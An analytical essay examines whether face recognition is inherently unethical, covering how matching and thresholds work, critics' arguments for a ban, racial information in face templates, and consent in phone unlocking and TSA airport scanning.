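# Is face recognition inherently unethical? Its uses in advertising, policing and surveillance

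## How face recognition works and what "inherently unethical" could mean

Face recognition software compares faces to decide whether two images show the same person. People use it to unlock phones and pass through automated passport gates, and police forces use it to search large stores of photographs for a suspect. An estimated 131 million Americans use face recognition daily, according to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists. The report also lists very different uses, such as the Chinese government's surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

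Some critics of face recognition, including the scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger, want to ban the technology itself. Defenders point to security, convenience and missing children found, and would judge each use separately. Leslie (2020), in *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies*, complained that public debate had mostly taken the technology's existence for granted and gone straight to repairing its faults, skipping the more basic question of whether anyone should be building it. Addressing that question requires some idea of what the software does. It also requires settling what "inherently unethical" means, because the phrase can refer to at least three different claims.

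### From image to decision

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers recording brightness and colour, and face recognition software works only from those numbers. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, divided the process into detecting and aligning the face, computing a template, comparing templates and applying a threshold. Patrick Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government body that runs the best-known public accuracy tests of these systems.

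The software first detects a face. Leslie describes a method that Paul Viola and Michael Jones created in 2001, in which the program slides simple rectangular patterns across the grid and looks for changes in brightness that faces tend to share, such as the edge between the eyes and the forehead. This method locates a face but does not distinguish one face from another. The software then turns and scales the face to a standard position and size so that later steps can compare it with other faces.

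Next the software computes a face template, a list of numbers that represents the face. It usually does this with a convolutional neural network, which passes the image through many layers. Early layers respond to edges and dots, later ones to noses and eyes, and still later ones to larger facial structures. The network learns these features from pairs of photographs. Developers adjust its parameters, typically tens of millions of numbers, so that it scores two pictures of the same person as more alike and pictures of different people as less alike. A trained network can also produce templates for people who were not in the training data, so an operator needs only a photograph of a person, not their participation or knowledge.

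The system compares two templates and computes a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, which somebody has to choose, the system reports a match.

This sequence is used for two different tasks, verification and identification. Verification is a one-to-one comparison that checks whether a person is who they say they are. Identification is a one-to-many search to find out who in a database, if anyone, the person is. A phone performs verification, and when it rejects a stranger's face it cannot find out who the stranger is, as Selwyn, Andrejevic and colleagues point out in *Facial Recognition Technology*. Identification includes live face recognition, which checks passers-by on camera against a watchlist (the set of faces the system is told to look for), and retrospective search, which looks in a database for a face from an existing photograph or recording. Some searches apply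 no threshold and return the closest faces for a person to examine, so they always return somebody, even if the person sought is not in the database. NIST (2020) treats this practice separately, as "investigation".

A third task, face analysis, is estimating traits such as age, sex or mood from a face without establishing who the person is. Arguments about face recognition often cite evidence about face analysis. For example, the influential Gender Shades study of 2018 found much poorer results for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. But as the Federation of American Scientists notes, it tested software that guesses gender, not face recognition.

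### Two kinds of error

A false match occurs when a system reports a match between two different people, and a missed match occurs when it fails to match two images of the same person. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a tester runs ten pairs of photographs through a system that scores likeness from 0 to 100. Five pairs show the same person and score 94, 88, 81, 72 and 58. The other five show different people and score 76, 61, 43, 30 and 22.

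| Threshold | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0 |
| 70 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 | 0 | 2 |
| 90 | 0 | 4 |

No threshold gets all ten pairs right, because one pair of strangers scores higher than two of the true pairs. A better system would separate the two groups of scores more clearly, but the operator of a given system can only choose which error to have more of. The sensible choice depends on the use. A missed match on a phone means its owner spends a few seconds typing a passcode, so a high threshold makes sense. A detective looking for a kidnapper may prefer a low threshold and accept more false leads, though the strangers who are wrongly matched bear the consequences.

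A dispute over Amazon's Rekognition system shows how much the match threshold matters. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through it at the default threshold of 80% and got 28 false matches with mugshots. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU answered that a product with inaccurate default settings and little guidance was dangerous in itself. Both sides had a point, and customers do leave default settings unchanged.

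Searching a larger database gives more chances of a false match. Suppose the threshold is set so that two strangers falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons. The chance of at least one false match is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is that rate and *N* is the number of faces searched. This formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true because of relatives and lookalikes. The chance is about 1% for a search of 1,000 faces and about 63% for 100,000. A search of a million faces would produce ten false matches on average. Operators of large databases therefore need far stricter thresholds, which miss more of the people they are looking for.

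A system that correctly ignores 99.9% of people who aren't on the watchlist can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because so few people in a crowd are on the list. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. If the system raises a false alert for one in every thousand of the others, the operator gets about 100 false alerts and at most ten correct ones.

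### Accuracy in the laboratory and on the street

Face recognition has become much more accurate. In 2018 NIST reported that 0.2% of searches failed to return the matching photograph from a database, compared with 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. Grother credited the industry's move to convolutional neural networks. The Federation of American Scientists says errors have roughly halved every two years over several decades. NIST also runs a verification test that compares two mugshots. As of 30 March 2026, the best system in that test missed about one true match in 500 when the threshold was set to allow one false match in a million.

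In identification tests, the best system by 2025 missed about one true match in 2,000 when searching 1.6 million mugshots, and produced a false match in about one search in 300. Because each search compares a face with all 1.6 million photos, that is about one false match in 500 million comparisons.

These figures are for the most accurate algorithms, which buyers do not always choose. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported in March 2026 that NIST's one-to-one test covered more than 350 algorithms. The one ranked 112th on border photographs missed about 1.1% of true matches at the same one-in-a-million setting. These differences may matter less with time, as *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported in August that the gaps in NIST's identification results were narrowing. But entering NIST's tests is voluntary, so a vendor can sell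 a system that NIST has never measured. Error rates also differ by race and sex, and *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that this was still the case.

Poor image quality is a larger difficulty. A person posing for a mugshot or a passport faces the camera, close up and in decent light. When the best mugshot system compared kiosk camera pictures with visa photographs, it missed about one true match in 30, some 18 times its error rate on mugshots. Even a kiosk is a fairly orderly setting. On a street, the face may be distant, blurred, turned away or half covered by a hand. The Federation's report suggests that identification from poor images may produce errors many orders of magnitude more often than verification under controlled conditions. Nobody can give a firm figure, because researchers lack large collections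 of such images with known identities. A vendor who quotes a NIST score to support a street camera system is therefore using a result from a much easier task.

### Three readings of "inherently unethical"

A critic who calls face recognition *wrong in itself* claims that processing a face this way wrongs someone whatever the consequences, even if the system makes no errors and its operator means well. The critic must therefore name a feature that every use shares and that is wrong wherever it occurs. Identifying people without their agreement is not such a feature, because someone who unlocks their own phone with their face has agreed to it. Every use does turn a face into numbers, but fingerprint matching does much the same to a finger, so a critic who objects to this must either condemn fingerprint matching too or explain what is special about faces. A single use about which nobody has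 a legitimate complaint would disprove the claim.

In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues make roughly the kind of argument that could show a technology to be inherently unethical. They hold that software that classifies people by gender does harm even when its answer is correct, because it can promote stereotypes and it excludes transgender and non-binary people. If they are right, better accuracy cannot make that task harmless. But the task is a form of face analysis, and the harm comes from sorting people into categories. Software that only checks whether two photographs show the same person does not sort people this way.

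The claim that face recognition is *wrong on balance* means that nearly every use does more harm than good. Testing it would require an inventory of uses with the harms and benefits of each, including those from error and abuse. The result would depend on how the uses were weighted. Phone unlocking may far outnumber all other scans, but if uses are weighted by seriousness, one government's campaign against a minority could outweigh billions of unlocked phones. Selwyn and colleagues list uses that even firm opponents struggle to reject, such as reuniting lost children with their families and identifying disaster victims. A few such exceptions don't refute a claim about *nearly* every use, but they weaken its support for a use-independent ban, which would prohibit the technology whatever the purpose, because legislators who can name the good exceptions can write them into the law.

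More accurate software would not settle the matter in favour of face recognition's defenders. Fewer innocent people would be stopped because of false matches, but it would also be easier to follow the person being sought everywhere.

Critics who think face recognition *wrong to permit* concede that some uses are harmless alone, but object that allowing them makes grave abuse too likely. They usually fear the loss of obscurity, the protection people have when it takes effort to find out who they are or where they have been. The example of a harmless phone lock doesn't refute this objection, which is the main reason to take it seriously, but critics still have to explain how allowing the phone lock would lead to abuse. One possible explanation is normalisation, the process by which people grow used to a practice and stop objecting to its extension. Selwyn and colleagues argue that everyday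 uses, from airport gates to school canteen payments, already normalise a technology that people find controversial in police hands. Another possible explanation is shared equipment, since an operator can buy cameras and photo databases for one purpose and then use them for another.

Judged by consequences, a total ban on face recognition should be compared with a law that bans only the dangerous uses. Let *p* be the probability of grave abuse under the partial ban and *q* the probability under the total ban. Let *H* be the harm of the abuse and *B* the benefit of the harmless uses that a total ban would sacrifice. The total ban is the better law only if (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *B*. Even an enormous *H* is not enough to justify it if *p* and *q* are nearly equal. They may well be under a government determined to track its own population, because it will not obey its own prohibition.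 Where courts work, a total ban might be easier to enforce than a list of exceptions, so *q* could be well below *p*.

Cases where operators extended systems from mild uses to grave ones, or where narrow bans eroded, would support this reading. Places where nearly everyone unlocks a phone by face but limits on police use have held would weaken it. Selwyn and colleagues report that proponents of the technology reply that nobody can "dis-invent" it, which amounts to saying that *q* cannot be made low. Leslie, by contrast, saw company moratoria, lawsuits and local bans as signs that its spread could be checked.

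Any ban also needs a definition of face recognition, and the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) found no universally accepted one. If the definition included face analysis, the ban would cover advertising screens that guess a shopper's age. Lawmakers who limited it to identification would exclude face unlock on phones, but they would also be accepting that what the software does makes a moral difference.

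### Questions to put to every use

Each reading has to meet particular cases, and the same questions apply to all of them.

- What good does the use do, and for whom? Saving a few seconds in a queue weighs less than finding a missing child.
- Would something less intrusive do as well? A passcode also unlocks a phone, while a lost child too young to give a name leaves fewer alternatives.
- Who bears the errors? Sometimes it is the person who chose the system, and sometimes a stranger who resembles a suspect.
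- Can the people scanned refuse, and at what cost? Refusal means little if they do not know about the camera or have no other way in.
- What else could the system be turned to? A template that stays on one phone offers an operator much less to misuse than a searchable database joined to a network of street cameras.

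## The proposal to condemn the technology outright

Two essays published within a year of each other argue for condemning face recognition outright. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, object to what its operators can do to a whole population. Luke Stark, who studies the ethics and social effects of computing, objects to measuring faces at all, no matter who does it or how well.

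### The loss of obscurity

In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (August 2018), Hartzog and Selinger called the technology "the most uniquely dangerous surveillance mechanism ever invented". Their argument can be set out in seven steps, the sixth of which comes from a companion essay, Hartzog's *Amazon Needs to Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tech for the Government*.

1. People cannot easily hide or change their faces, and a camera can capture a face from a distance.
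2. Databases that link faces to names already exist, such as driving licence records.
3. Cameras are cheap and already widespread.
4. Face recognition therefore lets whoever controls the cameras and databases identify almost anyone in public, which destroys obscurity.
5. The loss of obscurity outweighs any benefit of the technology.
6. Rules that allow some uses and forbid others cannot prevent this loss.
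7. The law should therefore ban the technology whatever its purpose.

Obscurity is weaker than secrecy. Someone who walks into a clinic shows their face to everybody on the pavement, but most of those people don't know the person's name and soon forget the face. In *When Selfies Become Surveillance Beacons* (2016), a piece for the Schirn, a German exhibition hall, Selinger and Hartzog argued that people are relaxed about showing their faces because the habit formed when most strangers were hard to identify. People can remember only so many faces and meet only so many people, but a machine that stores templates has neither limit.

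Selinger and Hartzog value obscurity mainly for the freedom it gives. People can go where they like knowing that a stranger's judgement of them will be brief, and they keep some control over what others learn about their lives. Selinger and Hartzog imagined parishioners going to church only because cameras would otherwise expose their absence. Kaplan (2023) adds in *To be a face in the crowd* that face recognition changes the ethics of ordinary video surveillance, because the footage is no longer anonymous and an operator can combine many sightings of one person into a detailed psychological profile.

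The claim that faces are hard to hide is largely true, and this difficulty distinguishes them from other biometrics. In *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*, which Stanford's Center for Internet and Society excerpted, Hartzog contrasted faces with fingerprints, which nobody can read from across a street. Mobile phones also reveal where people have been, but people can leave them at home.

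The claims about databases and cameras are also true, but they describe arrangements that a legislature could change without restricting the software. It could bar police and shops from using licence photographs, or forbid anyone to connect those photographs to street cameras. The conclusion that operators can identify almost anyone in public is somewhat overstated, because street images still cause many errors. But accuracy has improved quickly, so those errors are a poor reason for comfort.

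It is much harder to show that the loss of obscurity outweighs *any* benefit. Obscurity protects burglars as well as protesters. Northeastern University's *Introduction to Identification Technologies* points out that it makes it difficult for police to trace a suspect from a security camera image. A fair comparison would have to count the harm to burglars' victims. Hartzog said in Northeastern Global News' *How can we protect our privacy in the era of facial recognition?* that he could not "envision any reality where people are better off" with the technology, even if operators needed permission, but this is more a conviction than a weighing of harms and benefits.

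Hartzog gives a better argument in the Amazon essay. He argues that cars, databases and the internet have done so much good that it makes sense to keep them and limit the harm with rules, whereas the most advertised benefits of face recognition would require surveillance everywhere. This is true of spotting fugitives or missing people in a crowd, since a system can only find them where it has cameras. But a phone lock needs only one camera and one face, and a disaster victim can be identified from photographs already on file. Neither use reduces anyone's obscurity in public, so anyone who wants to ban them has to argue that rules cannot keep them separate from the other uses.

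Some people who fear the loss of obscurity reject that claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants to ban government use but opposes a ban on private use, partly because some people may want to lock their phones this way. It would instead require companies to get informed, opt-in consent. Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, reply that individual consent cannot protect an interest that people share. Hartzog, in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, adds that even benign uses begin to normalise the technology, and that American law speeds this up. Both claims are about how people and institutions will behave, so nobody can establish them by examining the software.

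Hartzog and his co-author argue that it is wrong to permit face recognition and, with weaker support, that it is wrong on balance. They do not argue that processing a face is wrong in itself, although Hartzog writes of something "inherently toxic". The Berkman Klein Center's *What Happens When Employers Can Read Your Facial Expressions?* (2019) quotes them as allowing that future policies might justify lifting a ban, though "we doubt it". If processing a face wronged someone regardless of the consequences, no policy could make it acceptable.

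### Numbers attached to faces

Stark (2019), then a researcher at Microsoft, thought Hartzog and Selinger were right to worry but had missed a deeper fault. In *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, Stark wrote that the basic problem with facial recognition systems is that they "attach numerical values to the human face at all". The argument has five steps.

1. Face recognition has to turn faces into numerical values and compare them.
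2. Systems that classify human bodies through data in this way always help to define race and make it visible.
3. This does grave social harm even if the system is perfectly accurate.
4. The benefits are meagre, because other methods do almost all the same jobs as well.
5. Society should therefore control face recognition as strictly as plutonium and ban it for almost all practical purposes.

If this is right, better engineering cannot make face recognition ethical. Stark argues that the technology would push even a society without racism towards racism.

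The second step draws on Simone Browne, a scholar of surveillance and race, who uses the term "digital epidermalization" for the way technical classification imposes race on the body. Stark regards face recognition as another way of sorting people into racial groups, rather than a way of detecting a biological fact. Human genetic variation follows geography to some extent, but it does not match the racial groups that societies recognise. Those groups exist because people and institutions keep sorting one another into them.

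Stark says that all racism involves essentialising, which means stripping away context to concentrate on a few features, but that not all essentialising is racist. A template strips away context, but by his account that alone does not make it racist. The argument is incomplete without some evidence that templates sort people by race.

Several of the essay's examples concern software other than face recognition. Snapchat released a "Bob Marley" filter in 2016 that many commentators called digital blackface, and in 2017 the app FaceApp offered a "Hot" filter that lightened people's skin. Both filters alter pictures of faces without identifying anyone. Stark also cites the Gender Shades study of software that guesses gender. These examples are good reasons to object to those products, but they provide little evidence about face recognition.

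### What templates reveal about race

A template may contain information that the matching system does not output, such as a person's race. Researchers look for it by training a second program, a classifier, to predict people's traits from their templates alone.

Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues did this for 113 traits in *Beyond Identity* (2020), using templates from two popular recognition networks, FaceNet and ArcFace. They trained the classifier on some people and tested it on others. With FaceNet templates, it could tell whether the labels "Asian", "Black" and "White" applied to a face with 95% to 97% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With ArcFace templates, its accuracy was only 63% to 74%. The researchers expected better results from ArcFace with more training data, and a later experiment suggests they were right. In *TEMPER* (2026), Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues trained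 classifiers on 3.1 million images. The best of them assigned people to one of four ethnic groups from their ArcFace templates with 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%.

The networks record ethnicity, though nobody trained them to, and they retain much else that a recognition system is supposed to ignore. Terhörst and colleagues could predict beards, hair colour and glasses more easily than the shape of a nose or mouth.

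The presence of this information does not show how much a matching system relies on it. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, measured this for five commercial face recognition algorithms, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. They collected similarity scores for 333 volunteers and ran a commercial iris recognition algorithm for comparison. All five face algorithms, but not the iris algorithm, gave two strangers a higher score if they shared a race and gender.

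The researchers then separated the variation in the scores into patterns and checked which ones grouped people by race and gender. Grouping by race and gender accounted for 10% of the variation on average, ranging from 6% to 14% between algorithms, and for less than 2% with irises. So most of what the face algorithms used had nothing to do with race or gender, but the part that did can still cause harm. If police search a database made up mainly of Black men for a Black man who isn't in it, the closest stranger will tend to score higher than if they had searched for a white woman.

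Engineers can reduce the racial information, but this makes the software less accurate. When Howard and colleagues discarded the patterns that grouped people, the software rated strangers of the same race and gender as less alike, but it also became somewhat worse at telling individuals apart. Öztürk and colleagues found a similar loss at a threshold that allowed one false match per thousand comparisons. The software confirmed 97.6% of pairs of images of the same person with ordinary templates, and 79.6% after the researchers had altered the templates until classifiers could barely beat chance at guessing ethnicity. Classifiers trained on images closer to the test set still did slightly better than chance.

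Öztürk and colleagues also prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. If each person has one ethnic label, a template that identifies a person with certainty also determines that person's label. Such a template therefore cannot be independent of ethnicity.

This argument applies to every identifier, so it does not prove Stark's claim. Anyone with a list of passport holders and their ethnic groups can also look up a holder's ethnicity from a passport number. The experiments are evidence against face templates in particular, because the classifiers worked on people who were not in their training data, which would be impossible with passport numbers. Whoever steals or buys a database of face templates can sort the people in it by apparent race without knowing their names.

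Encryption offers some protection. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) tested several ways of protecting stored templates and found that only encryption kept them from leaking personal traits.

Stark's second step is therefore too strong. A template makes racial sorting possible, as a photograph does, but someone still has to do the sorting. This supports strict rules on who may hold large stores of templates and what analyses they may run on them, but it does not show that a phone imposes a race on its owner when it unlocks.

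### Fingerprints, irises and passport photographs

Fingerprint and iris systems also turn part of a body into numbers, yet Howard and colleagues found that race and gender explained almost none of the variation in iris scores. This is a problem for Stark, because it means that the racialising cannot come from turning bodies into numbers.

A passport photograph plainly shows skin colour and features, in a pose that the state prescribes, and a border officer can compare it with the traveller's face without computing anything. Someone who objects to official records that display race, or that force faces into a standard format, should therefore object to the photograph before the template that software computes from it. Stark could reply that software can compare far more faces than any officer could. That is true, but it is an objection to scale, and Hartzog and Selinger argue it better.

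Some critics also point to history. In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, da Hora (2026) recalls that Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, also described regression to the mean, and that his follower Karl Pearson developed the correlation coefficient. This history is a reason to scrutinize how people use statistics about human bodies, but not to reject the methods, since researchers who document racial discrimination also use correlation.

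The rest of da Hora's argument is a more careful version of Stark's. Da Hora, a Brazilian computer scientist, objects that the software forces the face into a standard geometry and treats whatever doesn't fit as noise. Institutions then trust the resulting score over a person's own word about who they are. Da Hora calls this "computational epistemicide", adapting a term the philosopher Sueli Carneiro uses for the denial of Black people's authority as knowers.

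Da Hora acknowledges the objection that thermometers and scales also reduce bodies to numbers, and agrees that measurement is not violence in itself. Da Hora argues that face recognition does harm because it standardises faces in societies that already treat some as more recognisable than others, and because it gives people no way to contest its terms. On this account, the wrong lies in imposing this form of identification on people when the stakes are unequal, not in identification itself.

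These concessions make the argument more plausible but narrow its reach. It applies to a welfare office that refuses payment to anyone its camera cannot match, but not to a person who sets up face unlock on their own phone and can type a passcode instead. Da Hora writes that in every documented deployment the people most exposed to surveillance are not those who decide whether to use the technology, but a phone's owner both chooses face unlock and is the person it scans. The argument supports abolishing compulsory face recognition by institutions, which would be a very large change but would still ban listed uses rather than the technology outright.

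Da Hora argues that defenders who cite missing children use an extraordinary case to justify a permanent infrastructure that scans everybody else. This may well be true of street cameras, but the argument is about what follows from permitting a good use, and no longer depends on there being anything wrong with measuring a face.

### Inferring character from faces

The objection to measurement is much stronger when software is used to judge a person's character. In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and the lawyer Jevan Hutson argue that using software to infer people's character, abilities or future behaviour from their appearance has revived physiognomy, the old pseudoscience of judging character from facial features. They want lawmakers to reject all such systems as unjust.

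An experiment that Terhörst and colleagues describe helps to show why accuracy would not make these systems acceptable. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to predict social traits, such as impulsiveness, warmth and anxiety, from face templates, and the classifiers were highly successful. But the correct answers came from people who had judged the faces, so the classifiers had learned which faces strike observers as impulsive, along with any prejudice in those judgements, and nothing about who acts on impulse. A more accurate version would reproduce the prejudice more faithfully, and an employer who used it to screen applicants would be acting on strangers' first impressions while believing that it measured the applicants' traits.

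*Facing Identity* (2024) raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can infer innate characteristics from a face at all. Matching faces is different because a tester who knows whether two photographs show the same person can count the errors.

TWIML AI's *Facebook Abandons Facial Recognition. Should Everyone Else Follow Suit?* (2021), the summary of an interview with Stark, describes drawing conclusions about people from their faces as "fundamental to facial recognition". This confuses face analysis with face recognition. Stark and Hutson could be right about every system they condemn, and a legislature could ban all of them, without affecting software that only matches faces. Their case comes close to showing that a kind of face analysis is wrong in itself, but it does not show this of face recognition.

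### A ban or a licence?

Stark chose plutonium for the comparison because it is highly toxic and has very few uses outside weapons, one of which is powering instruments on space probes. International agreements control it, and states avoid producing it where they can. Stark concludes that governments should treat face recognition in the same way and ban it "for almost all practical purposes".

The word "almost" leaves room for exceptions. Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president, had suggested that face recognition could help visually impaired people, and Stark accepts this as a possible exception. He suggests that the US Food and Drug Administration might regulate such devices, as it might other accessibility tools and clinical health apps. Stark is describing a licensing system that would grant very few licences, whereas a ban that applied regardless of use would forbid even devices for blind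 people.

The exception also changes what "inherently" can mean. Stark writes that face recognition is toxic "simply by being designed and built", whatever its makers intend. The device for blind people would then be toxic too, so he must think that its benefits and tight controls outweigh the toxicity. "Inherently" therefore has the same sense as in "plutonium is inherently radioactive". The hazard is always present, but people sometimes have good reason to accept it. The claim is now that face recognition is wrong on balance, which depends on its benefits being as meagre as Stark says.

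To show that they are, Stark borrows a rule from the researcher Sebastian Benthall that nobody should build a machine learning system to make a class of decisions if a better system without machine learning already exists. Stark compares using face recognition to confirm identity online to heating houses with plutonium, because other methods work as well at far less risk. The argument is fair for logging in, where passwords and security keys are available, but much weaker for identifying an unknown face. Passwords and security keys are no help to an investigator who has only a photograph of a child, and nobody can look through 1.6 million pictures by eye in a reasonable time.

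Good alternatives are easiest to find for verification, which threatens obscurity least, and scarcest for identification, which threatens it most but can also do the most good. This is a difficulty for the whole argument, because a single verdict on "the benefits of face recognition" misses the difference. A lawmaker who weighed the two tasks separately might well decide to license both, on very different terms.

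Plutonium is also easier to control than face recognition software. Making it takes a nuclear reactor, and inspectors can weigh and guard the stock. Anyone can copy a face recognition program, and hundreds of algorithms already exist. A licensing authority would have to monitor things that are harder to hide, such as large photograph databases and camera networks. A ban would face the same problem, since inspectors cannot confirm that every copy of a program has been deleted.

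Leslie cites the same comparison among several stark warnings but draws a milder conclusion. As a minimum, Leslie asks for governance that makes the design and use of these systems transparent and accountable, and that requires builders and users to show that their practices are safe and fair. These demands are much closer to the rules for a licensed hazard than to a prohibition.

### Whether a technology can carry values

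A common reply to both essays is that software is neither good nor bad and only its uses deserve judgement. Philosophers call this the value-neutrality thesis. According to an essay from the IEET, a technology think tank, the thesis appeals particularly to engineers because it seems to free them from responsibility for what others do with their inventions.

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) made the classic case that people can judge machines for the ways they "embody specific forms of power and authority", as well as for their efficiency and side effects. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, saw "an obvious wisdom" in studying the social system around a technology but thought that this left something out. His plainest example was the atom bomb, which is so deadly that it requires a rigid, centralised chain of command for as long as it exists, even in a democracy.

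Face recognition gives a mixed result on this test. Searching for faces across a whole country requires someone to hold the photographs and connect the cameras, and whoever does this gains power over everyone else. A phone that checks its owner's face needs no central authority, though both systems can use the same kind of network to compute templates. If face recognition is political, it is the database and the cameras that make it so, and a critic who follows Winner should object to those.

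In *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014), the philosopher of technology Joseph Pitt argues that people, not objects, have values. He challenges opponents to explain how a value could be *in* an object, except as a figure of speech. Few philosophers defend the neutrality of technology so openly, and Heyndels names Pitt as the clear exception. Critics answer that guns make people much more likely to die in a particular way. Pitt can agree, since this is a claim about what people do when they have guns.

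David Morrow, whose dispute with Pitt is the subject of Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) in *The Ethics of Technology*, found a way round this impasse. He argued that a new technology can do harm on balance even if none of its users has bad motives, because each can benefit from doing something that hurts everyone when they all do it. Suppose every shop in a town installs face recognition to keep out known thieves. Each owner has a decent reason, but nobody can then shop there unrecognised. Hartzog and Selinger fear this kind of loss, and it can be explained without assuming that values are built into the code.

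Of the three readings, only *wrong in itself* requires Winner to be right that technologies can have values, and only in Stark's form, which condemns the software for having been built, before anyone has used it. A critic who argues that face recognition is wrong on balance, or wrong to permit, needs evidence of what people do with it and are likely to do next. Pitt could accept that evidence and support a total ban, just as someone can want hand grenades kept out of private hands without believing that a grenade has values.

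## Unlocking phones and boarding flights: does consent make it acceptable?

The most familiar use of face recognition is unlocking a phone. The owner switches it on, it only has to recognise their face, and they can use a passcode instead. If consent can ever make face recognition acceptable, it should do so here. Airport checks make a similar comparison, but a government agency runs the camera, and travellers must decide whether to refuse while trying to catch a flight.

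### One face, one template

To set up face unlock, the owner looks into the camera, and the phone stores a template of their face. When someone tries to unlock the phone, it compares that person's face with that one template. If they don't match, the passcode screen comes up.

Hartzog and Selinger want face recognition banned, but in *Privacy Nicks*, written with the computer science researcher Johanna Gunawan, they describe the first release of Apple's Face ID, in 2017, as "barely a privacy encroachment at all". Face ID encrypts the user's face template and keeps it on the phone, so Apple does not build up a collection of names and faces that other companies or government agencies could search.

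Unlocking a phone is the strongest counterexample to the claim that face recognition is wrong in itself, because it is hard to find anyone with a legitimate complaint. The owner chose the feature. A stranger who picks up the phone has not agreed to a scan, but the phone cannot identify them. If a developer trained the software on people's photographs without asking them, those people may have a better complaint. But the developer could have trained the same software on pictures of volunteers, so their complaint is about how the company got its data.

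The most serious complaint about face unlock, made by Hartzog and colleagues, is that a police officer can open a phone by holding it up to its owner's face. This is much easier than getting a passcode from someone who refuses to give it. It is a real drawback, and some owners would be wise to turn the feature off. But the possible wrong is the officer overriding the owner's refusal, which is no reason to object to owners unlocking their own phones.

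### What happens at an American airport

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, has two face recognition programmes (van der Velde, *TSA's face scan is two programs*, November 2026). The smaller one, Touchless ID, operates at 65 airports and only covers travellers who sign up. The larger one is the default at ordinary checkpoints in hundreds of airports. The traveller's licence or passport goes into a machine, a camera photographs their face, and software checks whether it matches the photograph on the document.

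An airport that checks a traveller's face against the photograph in a government-issued document is doing verification, as a phone does, but the traveller controls neither the machine nor the photograph. Robison-Greene (2023) noted in *Privacy, Discrimination, and Facial Recognition at Airports* that some airports compare the face with a database instead of a document, which means that somebody has to hold the photographs centrally.

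Customs and Border Protection, a separate agency from the TSA, checks faces on international journeys under its own rules. It deletes photographs of US citizens within 12 hours but keeps non-citizens' face data for up to 75 years, according to *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional*, a newsletter article from The BL:UF. In *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel*, Liang (2026) reported in September on new TSA gates that scan faces and on wider face checks by the border agency.

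Domestic travellers can decline the TSA's face scan by telling the officer they don't want to be photographed. The officer then checks their document as usual. In *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*, Miller (2026) wrote at the end of November that refusing would almost certainly have no major repercussions.

Many travellers do not know that they can refuse face recognition at airport security. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, collected 420 reports from travellers at 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. According to University of Oxford's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), officers had not told 99% of the travellers that they could opt out, and half did not report seeing a sign. Of those who did opt out, 67% described verbal abuse, public shaming or what they took to be extra scrutiny. In Marketplace's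 *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025), Joy Buolamwini, the League's founder, said that 74% of the people surveyed were unaware that they could refuse.

These percentages do not describe American travellers in general. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Comply to Fly?* reports that the group recruited volunteers, told them about the right to opt out and ran social media campaigns alongside the survey. People with a bad experience had more reason to respond, so 67% is probably too high. The use of volunteers is less likely to explain the 99% figure, because volunteering seems unlikely to make so many people miss an officer's explanation.

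A federal watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reached a similar conclusion about notice. Its staff completed a six-year review of the programme in May 2025 and found that signs and officers' instructions often failed to make clear that the scan was voluntary. In one of their examples, described in Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*, an agent wrongly told Senator Jeff Merkley that opting out would cause a delay. The staff said participation must stay optional. They also found, according to EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025), that the privacy chief of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, had never carried out a compliance review required by the department's own rules.

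In September 2026 the department's inspector general published a summary of an audit that found a "significant weakness" in the protection of passengers' data (quoted in Cope and Ladun, 2026, *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data*). Without the TSA's knowledge, the company that supplies the machines could extract images of passports and driving licences (Kimery, 2026, *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access*). According to a Bureaucracy Times blog post, *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), this happened during troubleshooting and software upgrades, the TSA kept no log of it, and nobody could confirm whether the company had deleted what it took. The auditors found no fault with the TSA's routine deletion of data.

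They also ran covert tests of whether the system catches false documents and people of interest, but the details are classified. The public therefore cannot judge how much security the scans add, so it is hard to know what travellers get in return for their data.

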